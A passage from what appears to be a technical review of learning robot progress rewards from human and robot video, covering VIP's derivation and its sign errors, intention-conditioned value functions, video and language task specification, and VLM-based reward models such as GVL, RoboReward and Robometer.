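Motions that go out and back cause a different problem. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts something inside and withdraws its arm. The arm passes through the same position on the way in and out. If the first visit is four steps from the end and the second is one step from the end, a network that processes only one image at a time will predict about 2.5 steps for both. Its estimate of the steps remaining then no longer falls steadily, even in a perfect demonstration.

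Giving the network several recent frames can resolve this case, because they show the direction of movement, but it may not be enough for longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a robot has to pick up several objects, the first and second picks can look almost identical, and a short window of frames may not reach back far enough to tell them apart.

For a single pull on a drawer, a model can plausibly learn from frame order which way the drawer should move and roughly which stages come before others. It can't learn which drawer to open, because the frames run in the same order whichever drawer opens.

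## Training a distance-to-goal score without actions

Ma and colleagues trained VIP (value-implicit pre-training) on the distance to the end of a clip, which R3M's loss does not control. They treated human video as recorded practice from which one could in principle learn a policy, then rewrote that learning problem so that it contains no actions.

### How the actions drop out

Offline reinforcement learning looks for a good policy using recorded experience alone, with no further practice. It normally needs a record of every action, which Ego4D lacks. Ma and colleagues suppose that some unrecorded human action led from each frame to the next, and they write down the problem of finding the best human policy π for reaching a goal image g:

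maximise over π: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] − KL( d^π ‖ d^D )

The first part is the usual discounted total of rewards. In the second part, d^π is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on each observation–action pair, and d^D is the same share for the people in the videos. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. A policy therefore scores lower if it behaves unlike the people in the videos.

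Nobody can solve this problem directly, because the actions are unknown. But a maximisation under constraints often has a dual, an equivalent minimisation over a set of variables, one for each constraint. Here, the constraints require that the time a policy spends at an observation, summed over all the actions it takes there, equals the time it spends starting there plus the time it spends arriving from elsewhere. Each observation has one such constraint, however many actions are possible, so its variable V depends on the observation and the goal but not on any action.

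With the prices in place, the best d^π has a known solution, and substituting it leaves

minimise over V: (1 − γ) E[ V(start) ] + ln E[ exp( r(o) + γV(next) − V(o) ) ]

V is a goal-conditioned value function, and all its values here are for the same goal g. The exponent compares the value of a frame o with the reward at o plus the discounted value of the next frame. The first average is over the opening frames of clips and the second is over pairs of neighbouring frames, both of which can be taken from video.

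Removing the actions from the formula completely requires one more assumption. Strictly, V(next) should be the average value of everything that could follow the person's action. Ma and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so the next frame in the video is the only one that could have followed. If a drawer sticks on half of all pulls, this assumption is false, and the formula treats whichever result the video shows as certain.

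### The loss and its signs

Ma and colleagues set the reward to −1 for every frame except the goal, where it is 0. This needs no labels because the goal is the last frame of each sampled stretch of video. In VIP, unlike LIV, the stretch can end anywhere in the clip, so the goal can be a frame of a hand halfway to the handle as well as one of an open drawer.

They also avoid training a separate network for V. Instead, they use the negative of an embedding distance:

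V(o) = −d(o), where d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

and φ is the network that computes an image's embedding. In the full problem, training has to choose the embedding that makes the result of the minimisation above as large as possible. That is the same as minimising its negative, so both terms change sign. Ma and colleagues then use the inequality −ln E[exp(x)] ≤ ln E[exp(−x)] to move the second minus sign inside the exponential, which they found numerically more stable. The result is

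loss = (1 − γ) E[ d(start) ] + ln E[ exp( 1 + γd(next) − d(o) ) ]

Implementing VIP from the paper's main text gives a different loss from the one derived here. Equation 6 and the written-out algorithm have d(o) − γd(next) inside the exponential, with the signs of both distances flipped. The 2022 workshop version by Ma and colleagues has the same sign error. The PyTorch pseudocode in the full paper's appendix has the signs derived here, as does equation 1 of LIV, where Ma and colleagues restate the loss with a similarity in place of the negative distance.

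The difference matters. VIP uses a discount of 0.98. Suppose that a frame is ten steps from the goal and its distance should be 9.15, while the next frame's distance should be 8.31. The exponential then takes these values:

| Distances of the frame and the next one | Derived form | Printed form |
|---|---|---|
| 9.15, then 8.31 (closer to the goal) | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| 9.15, then 9.15 (no change) | 2.26 | 3.26 |
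| 8.31, then 9.15 (farther from the goal) | 5.21 | 1.42 |

Training lowers the loss, so the derived form favours distances that shrink towards the end of the clip, while the printed form favours distances that grow. For a single clip with each neighbouring pair counted once, the printed form is also lowest when every frame has the same embedding as the goal, which would give a robot no reward for moving. VIP gave usable rewards in its experiments, so the mistake is presumably in the typesetting rather than the training code.

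### What the distances should be

With a reward of −1 per step, a frame k steps from the goal has the value

V = −(1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^(k−1)) = −(1 − 0.98^k) / 0.02

Taking one step towards the goal raises the value by 0.98^(k−1).

| Steps from the goal | Value | Gain from the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −9.1 | 0.83 |
| 50 | −31.8 | 0.37 |
| 100 | −43.4 | 0.14 |
| 150 | −47.6 | 0.05 |

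VIP's value never falls below −50, so it distinguishes poorly between scenes that are both far from the goal. VIP's clips have 10 to 150 frames, and in the longest, the reward for the first step should be about a twentieth of the reward for the last.

The discounted distance partly helps with pauses and searches. In the earlier clip with a 60-frame search and a 40-frame pull, elapsed-time labels give the search 60% of the progress. With the discounted distance, the value rises from −43.4 to −27.7 during the search and from −27.7 to 0 during the pull, so the search gets 36%, which is still a lot given that the drawer stays shut during the search.

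The values in the table follow from the reward, but training does not settle on exactly these numbers. In a clip with a single step, the distance d should be 1, but the total loss is 1 − 0.98d, which keeps falling as d grows. In a longer clip of T steps, if the network multiplies all the correct distances by a factor s, the loss is 1 − s × 0.98^T, which also keeps falling as s grows. This happens because the method replaces the true value with an embedding distance and then minimises an upper bound.

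In practice, footage that moves away from the goal and VIP's small weight penalty probably limit the scale, because stretching the distances raises the loss on footage of that kind and the penalty discourages large weights. LIV limits the scale by construction, since its similarity is a cosine divided by 1 − γ and must lie between −50 and 50 when the discount γ is 0.98. VIP has no such built-in limit, so the order and relative spacing of its distances mean more than their size, and a reward built from them may need rescaling for each task.

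### Which frames move together and which apart

The first term of the loss, which has a weight of only 0.02, shortens the distance between the first frame of a clip and its goal frame. These are the two frames farthest apart in time, so the term does the reverse of ordinary time-contrastive training.

The one-step term indirectly pushes the middle frames away from the goal, though no term does so directly. For its exponent to be zero, each frame's distance from the goal must be 1 plus 0.98 times the next frame's distance. The last frame before the goal is then at a distance of 1, the one before that at 1.98 and the one before that at 2.94. The middle frames therefore spread out along a path, even though training compares them with each other only as neighbours. For each clip, VIP also adds three pairs of frames from other videos to this term, measured against the same goal.

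Ma and colleagues prove that the distance to the goal falls at every step along the quickest route, provided that an embedding distance can represent the optimal values. To illustrate this, they trained a two-dimensional embedding on 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot opening a sliding door. The path to the goal was smooth with VIP, but with R3M's version of the time-contrastive loss it had many local minima, where any small move looks like a step backwards and a robot following the reward would get stuck.

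### Tests in FrankaKitchen

Ma and colleagues tested VIP's reward in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen with a seven-jointed Franka arm. They used 12 tasks, three camera positions and three random seeds, for 108 runs per method. The robot started either close to the object, with 50 steps to finish, or in a default position, with 100 steps. The reward at each step was the reduction in distance to the goal image.

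They first used the reward for planning. At each step, a trajectory optimizer generated 32 sequences of 12 actions, ran them in the simulator, and scored each one by how close its last image was to the goal. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks this way, and a larger planning budget raised this to 44%. VIP was the only network tested that made real progress from the default position. The others included R3M, CLIP and two networks trained on still photographs, all of about the same size.

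They then trained policies by trial and error, using VIP for both the reward and the policy's input features. The policies succeeded 40% of the time overall. With the same features but a sparse reward, they solved none of the tasks. Policies with a sparse reward also made no progress when given the true positions of the robot and the objects, so the features did not cause the failure. This is strong evidence that a dense reward was necessary with this learning algorithm and up to a million steps of practice. Other algorithms explore differently, and some might succeed without one.

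Several further comparisons suggest that the training loss accounts for the results:

- Two other methods trained on the same Ego4D frames gave poor rewards, so the choice of video does not explain VIP's advantage.
- When policies learned by imitation instead, R3M's features gave 55.9% success and VIP's gave 53.6%. R3M is therefore about as good at representing a scene but much worse as a reward.
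- Ma and colleagues also trained a simpler version that only makes neighbouring values consistent, using a squared error and no term for the start frame. From the close starting position it beat all the earlier networks, but it did far worse than VIP from the default one.

The 30% figure is much higher than the 1.3% that LIV reached in FrankaKitchen after training on human video alone, but the tests were different. LIV's goal was given as a sentence, while VIP's was an image of the finished task, taken from the last frame of a successful robot demonstration. The same camera had filmed that demonstration in the same kitchen, so the test never required comparing a robot with a human hand. The planner could also test actions in the simulator before committing to them, which a real robot cannot do.

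Camera position also mattered. On 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward computed from at least one of the three cameras correlated strongly with a hand-written dense reward, with an R² of up to 0.95. On the other four, no camera gave a strong correlation. Someone setting up a real robot would also not know in advance which camera to choose.

### Adding an intention

VIP produces one value for each frame and goal. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, add a third input. Their intention-conditioned value function, or ICVF, estimates how likely an outcome is if someone acts with a particular aim:

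V(s, s₊, z) = E[ the sum of γ^t over the times t at which the scene is s₊ ]

Here s is the current scene, s₊ is a possible outcome, and z is the intention, which in the experiments is another scene the person wants to reach. The average is taken over what happens when the person starts from s and acts as well as possible for z.

For the chest of drawers, the outcome s₊ could be the open middle drawer. The value should be high if the intention z is also the open middle drawer and low if z is the open upper drawer. When s₊ and z are the same and the person reaches that state only once, after k steps, the value is γ^k. VIP's target is this number shifted and rescaled, so both methods encode the same distance. An ICVF also gives values for one drawer being opened while the person is trying to open the other.

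Video does not record intentions any more than it records actions. Ghosh and colleagues get around this by testing each step of video against many possible intentions:

1. Draw two neighbouring frames s and s′, an outcome s₊ and an intention z.
2. Work out whether the step from s to s′ served the intention, using the advantage A = r_z(s) + γV(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z), where r_z is 1 at the intended scene and 0 elsewhere.
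3. Move V(s, s₊, z) towards γV(s′, s₊, z), plus 1 if s is already the outcome. This counts with weight α if A is zero or more and 1 − α if it is negative, where α is at least one half and at most 1.

Step 3 is a temporal-difference update, which corrects an estimate using the estimate one moment later. With α at 0.9, a step that suits the intention gets nine times as much weight as one that does not. A clip of someone opening the upper drawer therefore strongly affects the values for that intention and weakly affects the values for opening the middle drawer.

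Like VIP, the method uses only the single next frame shown in the video. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it too optimistic when results depend on chance. For the drawer that sticks on half of all pulls, successful pulls get a weight of 0.9 and failed ones 0.1, so the value of the shut drawer ends up nine tenths of the way from the bad outcome to the good one instead of halfway. Ghosh and colleagues did not find this bias a major problem in their experiments, and they point to more complicated corrections.

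They used the ICVF to learn features, not to reward a robot. The function is a product of three parts,

V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

in which φ and ψ turn the scene and the outcome into vectors and T turns the intention into a matrix. After training they kept φ and used it as the starting point for a conventional value function, which then learned from a smaller dataset with actions and rewards.

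Pre-training on a million frames without actions raised success from 45% to 66% in a medium-sized simulated maze and from 18% to 32% in a large one. Learners that had the missing actions and rewards for all those frames reached 75% and 42%, so pre-training closed more than half of the gap in both mazes. A rival method that guessed the missing actions did about as well in the large maze, but the data with and without actions there came from the same simulated body.

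A test with different bodies is closer to the problem of human video. In a simple simulated world, agents of four shapes push blocks into a goal zone. VIP's features helped when the videos showed the same kind of agent that was later trained. When the videos showed only the other kinds, only the ICVF's features led to good performance, and guessing the actions failed completely. The ICVF also gave the best results on three of four Atari games after training on about 90 minutes of YouTube footage per game. None of these experiments used video of human hands, and a hand differs from a gripper much more than the simulated agents differ from each other.

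### V-PTR

Bhateja, Guo and colleagues applied the ICVF to human video in *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training* (2023). Their system, V-PTR, trains in three phases.

The first phase trains an ICVF on the subset of Ego4D that R3M and VIP used. The outcome for each start frame is the next frame, a later frame from the same video or a random frame from another video, and the intention is chosen similarly. Bhateja and colleagues randomly cropped the images and altered their colours because they worried that the network would pick up spurious similarities between consecutive frames. This should weaken cues like a drifting shadow, but not the sight of an approaching hand.

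The second phase uses about 150,000 steps of robot data from Bridge, a collection of demonstrations in toy kitchens. Starting from the image features of the first phase, the network uses the actions and rewards in this data to learn a Q-function, which estimates the value of a given action in a given scene.

In the third phase, the system learns the target task from ten demonstrations. These make up a tenth of each training batch. The rest is Bridge data, which keeps the network from overfitting to so few examples.

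V-PTR takes its reward from demonstrations of the target task, not from human video. The last three steps of each demonstration earn one point each, and all other steps earn nothing. Human video only gives the value function a better starting point for learning from this sparse reward. Bhateja and colleagues report that V-PTR generalised better than VIP on a real arm. This result supports learning values from human video, but it does not show that an ICVF would make a good progress reward, because V-PTR did not use it as one.

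### Spilling and unspilling

VIP's distance from one image to another is the same in both directions. This is roughly right for a drawer, which takes about as long to close as to open, but many household actions are much harder to undo than to do.

If knocking over a full glass takes 5 steps, and wiping the table and refilling the glass takes 200, the discounted distances should be 4.8 from full to spilled and 49.1 from spilled to full. VIP gives both directions the same distance. Video of people spilling drinks would train that distance towards 4.8, so when the goal is a full glass, VIP would rate a puddle on the table as close to the goal as a glass that needs 5 more steps of pouring. A robot that knocked the glass over would then lose very little reward.

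A quasimetric can represent both distances. This is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but can differ between the two directions. One simple version adds up only the increases in each coordinate:

d(o → g) = Σ max(0, gᵢ − oᵢ)

If the full glass has the coordinates (0, 49.1) and the spilled one (4.8, 0), a quasimetric distance can be 4.8 from full to spilled and 49.1 from spilled to full. Ma and colleagues cite 2022 work by Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola on learning quasimetrics, but VIP uses the ordinary distance.

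The ICVF and HOLD-R are not symmetric either. The ICVF has separate networks for the current scene and the outcome. The VLMs behind the reward models of 2025 and 2026 also avoid the constraint, because they output a score instead of a distance between two embeddings. *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2025) uses VLMs to estimate a temporal value "in context", meaning from the material in the model's input, without retraining.

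But a method that can represent the asymmetry still needs data to learn it from. Human video contains some spills and almost no footage of a spill running backwards. A quasimetric trained on ordinary clips would learn that the distance from full to spilled is short, but its return distance would be arbitrary. VIP's symmetry makes the return distance equally short, which is worse than an arbitrary value for spills but may help with drawers, where a clip of someone opening one also gives the right distance for closing it. More footage of people cleaning up would help a quasimetric learn the return distance, but it wouldn't help VIP, which can't fit different distances for the two directions.

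### People's routes and the robot's

All of these distances are learned from recorded human behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues object that VIP models the behaviour that produced the data, whereas their own method models what would happen under many different intentions. VIP's final loss suggests that the objection is fair, although in theory VIP also optimises for the best policy, subject to a penalty for departing from the data.

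Suppose a hand is on the handle of a shut drawer, 40 steps from the goal. In one clip the drawer starts to move in the next frame, and in another the hand rests and nothing changes. If the network has the correct distances, the exponential in VIP's loss is 1 for the first clip and 1.56 for the second. Training therefore gives more weight to the pause, which raises the handle frame's estimated distance to the goal. By contrast, the ICVF with α at 0.9 gives the pull nine times the weight of the pause. Its distances should therefore be closer to the fastest route in the footage than VIP's, which pauses should make longer.

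In an ablation, Ghosh and colleagues modelled only the behaviour that had produced the data instead of many intentions. Performance fell in their large mazes but not in the medium ones. For a short task like opening a drawer, modelling many intentions may make little difference.

Neither method can find a route that no person took. Someone might open a drawer by hooking two fingertips over its top edge, which a wide gripper cannot do. If many clips show this, a gripper hovering over the edge will look close to success and earn reward, while a slower grasp of the handle from below may score poorly because few people would use it. V-PTR's second phase is one way to correct such errors, since it teaches the network what a robot arm can do, but it requires the robot data that human video was supposed to replace.

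## Naming the task with a video or a sentence

VIP and HOLD take the goal as an image. To set the drawer task this way, somebody has to open the middle drawer, photograph it with the robot's camera and close it before practice starts. The photograph shows exactly which drawer should open and how far, but it shows irrelevant details just as precisely, such as the position of the arm or a mug on top of the chest. Somebody also has to take a new photograph whenever the camera moves.

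A single image can't specify some tasks. Chen and colleagues mention moving two objects apart, where success depends on how close together the objects were at the start. A demonstration video shows the start, the end and the procedure in between, and a person can film one in seconds by doing the task with their own hand. The model then has to separate what matters to the task from what doesn't, such as the hand.

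A sentence is the easiest way to name a task. "Open the middle drawer" needs no staging and still applies in another kitchen. But it doesn't specify how far to open the drawer, and the model has to connect the word "middle" with one of three nearly identical drawer fronts. Captions on human video may provide little training for this. The EPIC-KITCHENS captions that Ma and colleagues use to illustrate LIV include "open cabinet", "open door" and "open microwave", none of which distinguishes between two neighbouring doors.

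### Comparing two clips

The model that Chen and colleagues built in 2021, the domain-agnostic video discriminator or DVD, outputs the probability that two clips show the same task. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw one clip, a second clip with the same task label and a third with a different label. Each is a robot clip with probability one half, although the human clips are far more numerous.
2. Turn each clip into an embedding with a video network that stays fixed.
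3. Feed pairs of embeddings to a small network that outputs a probability R, and train it to lower

loss = −ln R(same task) − ln( 1 − R(different tasks) )

If R is 0.9 for the matching pair and 0.2 for the other, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22, or 0.33. The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus signs. Many pairs combine a human clip with a robot clip, and such pairs can match or not, so the presence of a hand doesn't show whether a pair matches.

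To set a new task, the user supplies one video of a person doing it. A second network, trained on footage from the robot's own scene, predicts what the camera would show after each of many candidate action sequences. DVD compares each predicted clip with the person's video and gives the whole short clip one score, rather than a progress value for each frame. The robot then carries out the sequence with the highest score.

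Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated table with a drawer, a faucet and a coffee cup. They used 853 to 3,170 clips from Something-Something V2 for each human action and 120 demonstrations for each robot task. They changed the colours of the scene, then also the camera position, then also the arrangement of the objects. In these altered scenes, adding human clips raised success by about 20 percentage points on average over robot clips alone. Cutting the robot demonstrations to 20 per task lowered success only slightly.

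The second test used three tasks that appeared in neither the human nor the robot clips used to train the small network. Success rates, in percent, were:

| Training clips | Close drawer | Turn faucet right | Push cup away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 67.3 | 1.0 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot and 3 human actions | 66.3 | 19.3 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Robot and 6 human actions | 59.0 | 17.0 | 56.3 | 44.1 |
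| Robot and 9 human actions | 57.7 | 52.7 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Robot and 12 human actions | 31.7 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 46.0 |

Random movements succeeded 20.4% of the time. When the model was trained only on robot clips, the arm often closed the drawer but almost never turned the faucet. Chen and colleagues suspect that it moved to the same part of the table regardless of the video. With human clips added, even of unrelated actions, the model seems to have learned to tell tasks apart. The human clips did not help with the drawer, where success fell by more than half once the training set contained 12 human actions.

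These tasks were not entirely new, because the fixed video network had already trained on all of Something-Something V2, including clips of the test actions. The robot-only version used the same network, so the comparison is fair, but both versions had learned from human video.

DVD also has a problem with the middle drawer that more clips of this kind would not fix. The labels in Something-Something V2 name the action but not the object, as in "Closing something". Clips of people opening the upper drawer and the middle drawer therefore count as the same task, and training raises the score for such a pair.

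### How LIV connects a picture to a sentence

LIV lets a sentence take the place of the goal image. It starts from CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text and places both kinds of embedding in the same space. Ma and colleagues then train both networks on captioned kitchen clips with two losses:

- VIP's loss, applied to images as before, makes the frames of a clip approach its last frame in order.
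- A contrastive loss moves that last frame towards the clip's caption, and moves the last frames of other clips away from it.

When both losses are low, the caption is close to the picture of the finished task, so frames that get closer to the picture should also get closer to the caption.

Ma and colleagues obtained the second loss from the first. If a caption l replaces the goal image, VIP's loss, written with a similarity S, is

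loss = −(1 − γ) E[ S(start, l) ] + ln E[ exp( S(o, l) + 1 − γS(next, l) ) ]

Now suppose that every clip consists of its last frame g, repeated. The start frame, the frame o and the next frame are then the same picture, and the exponent shrinks to 1 + (1 − γ)S. In LIV, S is a cosine divided by 1 − γ, so (1 − γ)S is simply the cosine c. The loss becomes

loss = −c(g, l) + ln E[ exp c(g′, l) ] + 1

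where g′ runs over the last frames of all the clips. Apart from the added 1, this is the loss that CLIP uses for photographs and captions. A captioned photograph is in effect a video of a task that is already finished, in which nothing more happens.

The derivation works only because g′ includes other clips. If it included only the clip that the caption describes, the first two terms would cancel and the loss would be 1 whatever the network computed.

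One practical benefit is that the two losses can have equal weight. For comparison, Ma and colleagues mixed CLIP's loss with a time-contrastive loss, but this mixture needed a different weight for each benchmark, and on MetaWorld training diverged at three of the four weights they tried. Their pre-training departs a little from the formula because they also kept the language version of VIP's loss, computed over whole clips, which gave better models in early experiments.

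### LIV's scores on new videos

On kitchen clips left out of LIV's training, the distances to the last frame and to the caption both fell as the person worked. Robot footage was a harder test because the pre-training clips contained no robots, but the distances still fell in several examples. When a robot putting a hat on a bottle lifted the hat higher than necessary, both distances rose briefly.

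One recording shows a robot doing two opposite things in turn, such as opening a fridge and then closing it. The score measured progress toward two goals, the last frame and a sentence describing the action in the middle of the recording. The two curves moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the score doesn't only follow elapsed time. If it did, it would have shown progress toward both goals at once.

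Ma and colleagues also report that on some robot videos, the distance to the sentence did not follow progress on the task. They suggest the camera angle, the robot's body, the wording of the command and the size of the network as possible causes. On a real arm placing toy fruit in containers, and in the simulated kitchen, LIV tracked progress towards an image, but it tracked progress towards a sentence only after they trained it further on footage from the same setting.

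In a later, much larger test, the failures look more typical than the successes. For their work on VLMs as value learners, Ma and colleagues took 20 recordings from each of 50 robot datasets and checked whether the scores put the frames in the right order. When the goal was a sentence, LIV's order was no better than random. LIV did far better when the goal was the last frame, but that is an easier problem because frames near the end of a recording usually look like the last one.

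The planning experiments show the same weakness. Ma and colleagues repeated the FrankaKitchen test with random sentences in place of the right ones, and the success rates, in percent, changed as follows:

| Reward | Right sentence | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, human video only | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| LIV, with robot data added | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| R3M's language score | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| R3M's language score, with robot data added | 16.1 | 0.0 |

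R3M's score did slightly better with the wrong sentence. Its training gives higher scores to frames that are farther apart in time, and such frames usually differ more, so the score tends to rise with any visible change in the scene. Most visible changes in this kitchen come from completing some task, so a planner using that score sometimes succeeds. A fixed opening movement also helped the planner by bringing the gripper close to the right object before the search began.

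Training on frame order helped even though the planner used only the last image of each candidate sequence. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on robot data with the caption loss alone, which gave 3.2% in FrankaKitchen and 30.7% in MetaWorld. LIV's full loss gave 15.2% and 45.3% on the same data. Most candidates presumably end with the task unfinished, so the reward has to rank half-done scenes, but the caption loss trains only on finished ones.

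### Similarity without a sense of time

The simplest way to compute a reward from a sentence is to use CLIP unchanged and take the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the camera image and a phrase such as "an open drawer". CLIP learned from captioned still pictures, so its training didn't require a half-open drawer to score between a shut one and an open one. CLIP's reward curves on robot videos were much noisier than LIV's.

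In MetaWorld, giving the planner three rounds of search instead of one raised LIV's success from 29.7% to 34% and lowered CLIP's from 18.2% to 14.7%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the longer search found images that CLIP scored too highly. CLIP's drop of 3.5 points is smaller than the reported margin of 4.4 points, so it is only weak evidence.

RoboCLIP, which Sumedh Sontakke and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares whole videos instead of single images. It embeds the robot's complete attempt with a network pre-trained on narrated instructional videos, then scores the attempt by its similarity to a sentence or a demonstration video. The score can therefore depend on movement, but the robot receives it only at the end of the attempt.

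Video-Language Critic (Minttu Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) also matches videos to captions, and adds a ranking loss meant to make the score rise during a successful attempt. In that respect it resembles LIV more than RoboCLIP. But it learned from the robot recordings in Open X-Embodiment, not from human video.

### Asking a general model for a percentage

Ma and colleagues found that asking a large VLM how complete the task is in each frame works badly. When the frames were in order, the model's estimates tended to rise steadily from start to finish, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. They suggest that VLMs learn to use frame order as a cue because they train on videos in their natural order.

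Their remedy, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes the cue:

1. Take 30 frames spread over the recording.
2. Give the model the task in words and the first frame, marked as the start.
3. Add the frames in random order and ask for a percentage for each. The model writes its answers one after another and can take the earlier ones into account.
4. Sort the answers back into the true order.

The first frame has to stay in place because videos of a drawer opening and closing contain the same pictures in opposite orders. If the first frame shows the drawer shut, only the opening order fits.

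Giving the model the frames together and shuffling them both improve GVL's results. On recordings from one robot dataset, the correlation between the percentages and the true order was 0.74 with GVL and −0.08 when the model received the frames one at a time. Without shuffling, successful and failed attempts had nearly the same distribution of scores.

GVL involves no training, so it can use human video only in the prompt, as a worked example with shuffled frames and correct percentages. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, the median correlation was 0.12 without an example and 0.37 with one robot demonstration of the task. A recording of a person doing the task also improved the scores. This may be the least demanding use of human video so far, since it needs only one clip and no training.

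GVL also did poorly on a drawer-opening task with the two-armed robot. The overhead camera did not show enough detail to judge progress, and the average correlation was only 0.09. GVL takes a complete recording as its input. Ma and colleagues used it to select and weight existing recordings, not to reward a robot during practice.

VLMs are least reliable when an attempt goes wrong, which is when a reward matters most. *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) inserted random movements into simulated expert demonstrations to make 543 videos with known progress. During these movements, the VLMs it tested were more likely to report events that had not happened, especially when given long sequences of frames.

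ROVER has the model split the task into parts, such as grasping a handle and then pulling it. For each part, the model receives at most three frames at a time: the first frame of that part, the previous frame and the current one. Schroeder and colleagues report that the resulting progress estimates agreed better with true progress than those of GVL or LIV. Limiting the frames is therefore another way, besides shuffling, to stop a model from relying on the order of a long video.

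TOPReward, described by Liang and colleagues, asks a VLM whether the video completes the task instead of asking it for a number. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer "true". A probability of 0.01 gives −4.6 and a probability of 0.2 gives −1.6, so the reward can rise well before "true" becomes the more likely answer. In tests on new robots and scenes, Liang and colleagues found that TOPReward was better than GVL at putting the frames of successful attempts in order, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.21 for GVL. But it was slightly worse at ranking good attempts above bad ones.

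### RoboReward's five grades

GVL, ROVER and TOPReward use a VLM as it is. Lee and colleagues instead trained RoboReward to grade a finished attempt on a fixed scale:

- 1 means that nothing relevant to the task changed.
- 2 means a small change that falls well short of the goal.
- 3 means good progress with a major requirement, or several requirements, unmet.
- 4 means that one minor requirement is missing.
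- 5 means that the scene meets every requirement.

The grades are whole numbers rather than a continuous score because people can apply them more consistently. The successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment all received a 5. At most 1,200 came from each of its datasets, so that repetitive datasets would not dominate. Real failures came from RoboArena recordings, where people had scored attempts by various robot policies.

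Most of the low grades come from changing the instruction while keeping the video. One model describes a successful recording in detail, another proposes instructions that the recording fulfils only partly or not at all, and a final check rejects doubtful cases. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf, which gets partial credit, or to clean the pot, which gets none.

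Unlike random pairing, this procedure can easily pair "open the middle drawer" with a video of the upper drawer opening. The number of these mismatched pairs in the training set depends on which instructions the language model proposed.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 graded examples and left the image-processing layers unchanged. The smaller model's average error on their benchmark was 0.845 grades. The error rose to 1.075 when the shortened videos were left out of training, and to 1.450 when the changed instructions were left out too. Part of the gain may reflect practice on the same kind of question, because most of the benchmark was made by the same procedure as the training data, although people checked every example. On the RoboArena attempts, where the failures are real, all three versions had an error of about 0.8.

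### Robometer's comparisons

Unlike RoboReward, Robometer was designed to work without a grade for every attempt. Liang and colleagues point out that it is hard to say how far a failed attempt got at each moment, but easy to say that it was worse than a success. Robometer therefore trains jointly on progress for each frame, success or failure for each frame, and which of two videos does the task better.

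Robometer uses the usual progress labels, frame number divided by clip length, only for successful demonstrations and sections of them. Recordings often continue after the task is done, so Liang and colleagues watched ten from each source to find where the task ended, which took about two minutes per source.

The comparisons come from three kinds of pair:

- A successful attempt should beat a failed or less complete attempt at the same instruction.
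- A video that matches the instruction should beat a video of another task, and every frame of the losing video gets a progress label of zero.
- A clip that runs forwards should beat one that turns back partway or runs in reverse, and the progress labels fall during the reversed part.

Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality. The network estimates progress from the current and earlier frames only, so it can score an attempt while the robot is still moving.

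On new robots and scenes, Liang and colleagues measured how well the model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A version trained on progress alone reached 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64. Across the same three versions, the correlation with frame order in successful videos barely changed (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94), which shows that a model can order the frames of a success almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising a failure.

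### Why robot data took over, and what human video adds

The methods differ widely in how much human video they used:

| Method | The user names the task with | Human video in its own training |
|---|---|---|
| DVD | A video | All of Something-Something V2 for its video network, then up to 12 actions in the task test |
| LIV | A sentence or an image | 90,000 EPIC-KITCHENS clips |
| RoboCLIP | A sentence or a video | Narrated instructional videos, for its video network |
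| Video-Language Critic | A sentence | None |
| GVL | A sentence or an image | None, though a human clip can serve as an example in the prompt |
| TOPReward | A sentence | None |
| RoboReward | A sentence | None |
| Robometer | A sentence | EPIC-KITCHENS and several sets that pair people with robots |

For the last four, the table omits any video used to train the underlying VLMs, which could be a great deal. Liang and colleagues list the training data for GVL and TOPReward as unknown.

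Three robot collections supply about 775,000 of Robometer's more than one million trajectories, while the datasets that pair people with robots supply about 36,000. This is partly because robot collections of this size now exist, and partly because robots running unattended produce many failures, which are rare in human video. Robometer includes 8,677 failed attempts from a single automated testing system.

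The VLMs probably also provide some of what human video once did. Chen and colleagues added human clips to expose their model to many scenes and objects, which a VLM has already seen in pretraining. When Liang and colleagues replaced the VLM in Robometer with a smaller network and trained it on the same million trajectories, the correlation with frame order fell from 0.94 to 0.51 and the score for ranking attempts fell from 0.64 to 0.01.

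Liang and colleagues kept some human video for two purposes. EPIC-KITCHENS adds kitchens that no robot has worked in, and paired recordings of a person and a robot doing the same task should make the score depend less on whether the hand is human or robotic. Their main ablations change the training objective, the failure data and the network, so they don't measure how much either kind of human video contributes. DVD still offers the clearest measurement of what human clips add when a user names a new task, but its robot-only version didn't use a VLM.

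## Using a video-prediction model as the reward

A network can also learn from video by predicting what happens next. If it has been trained on videos of good attempts at opening a drawer, it should give a high probability to the drawer sliding out once a gripper has closed on the handle. The robot then gets a reward whenever its next camera image is one the network rated likely.

This reward needs no goal image or progress labels, but it measures how typical the latest step is of the training videos, not how close the drawer is to being open. A robot can therefore score well without finishing the task, and the easiest way to do so may be to stay still.

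### VIPER

Most later work builds on VIPER or compares itself with it. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, set it up as follows:

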